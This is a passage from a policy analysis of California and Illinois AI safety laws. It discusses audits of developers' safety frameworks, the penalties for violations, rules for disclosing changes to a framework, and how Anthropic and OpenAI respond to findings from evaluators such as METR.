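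The audit also doesn't address the objection that a company's framework is too weak. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. Akerman compares this to securities law, which makes a company disclose its risks and leaves the public to judge them. A company whose framework sets a dangerously high threshold can pass the audit by following it.

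The penalties are small for companies of this size. ZwillGen puts California's at up to $1 million per violation, and a policy brief from the technology reseller Carahsoft lists Illinois's as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments due within a year average about $3 million every 23 minutes. A published finding that the company broke its own rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

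#### Changed promises

Illinois also makes a developer publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, and California has a similar rule. Such a rule would have been useful in 2025, when Anthropic's main list of policy changes didn't mention a promise it had dropped. But the rule covers only the framework that the law requires. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for compliance, so it can put more ambitious promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy and change them without triggering the rule. The justification also doesn't have to mention anything critics have said.

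#### Evaluators

Developers' voluntary arrangements with evaluators have so far dealt more with access than with the developer's duty to respond. The reported terms for METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic specify what the evaluators may see and publish, but set no deadline for Anthropic to answer a finding. OpenAI's terms for its assessors, as published and reported, also lack a deadline for OpenAI to answer.

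METR already does part of the Board's job when it reviews a risk report, by recording which objections it has withdrawn, downgraded or kept. It could do the rest with little extra work. For example, it could number its request that Anthropic's next staff survey offer an answer below 1%, ask for a reply within 90 days, and list the request as open until the new survey appeared. Anthropic could refuse, and METR could accept the refusal if the reason was good. METR's position would still be less secure than the Board's, because it needs the developer's permission to do another review.

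Illinois could require something similar by law. A developer would publish a reply to each of the auditor's recommendations alongside the audit. In each reply, it would say that it will make the change by a given date or meet the objective in another way, or it would refuse and give a reason. The next auditor, preferably from a different firm, would grade the replies. Writing ten short replies to ten recommendations would be little extra work for a company that has just been audited.

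Someone who thinks the thresholds are too high would have to raise that objection another way. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year and include any changes it recommends to the law. The bill sets no deadline for the legislature to reply.
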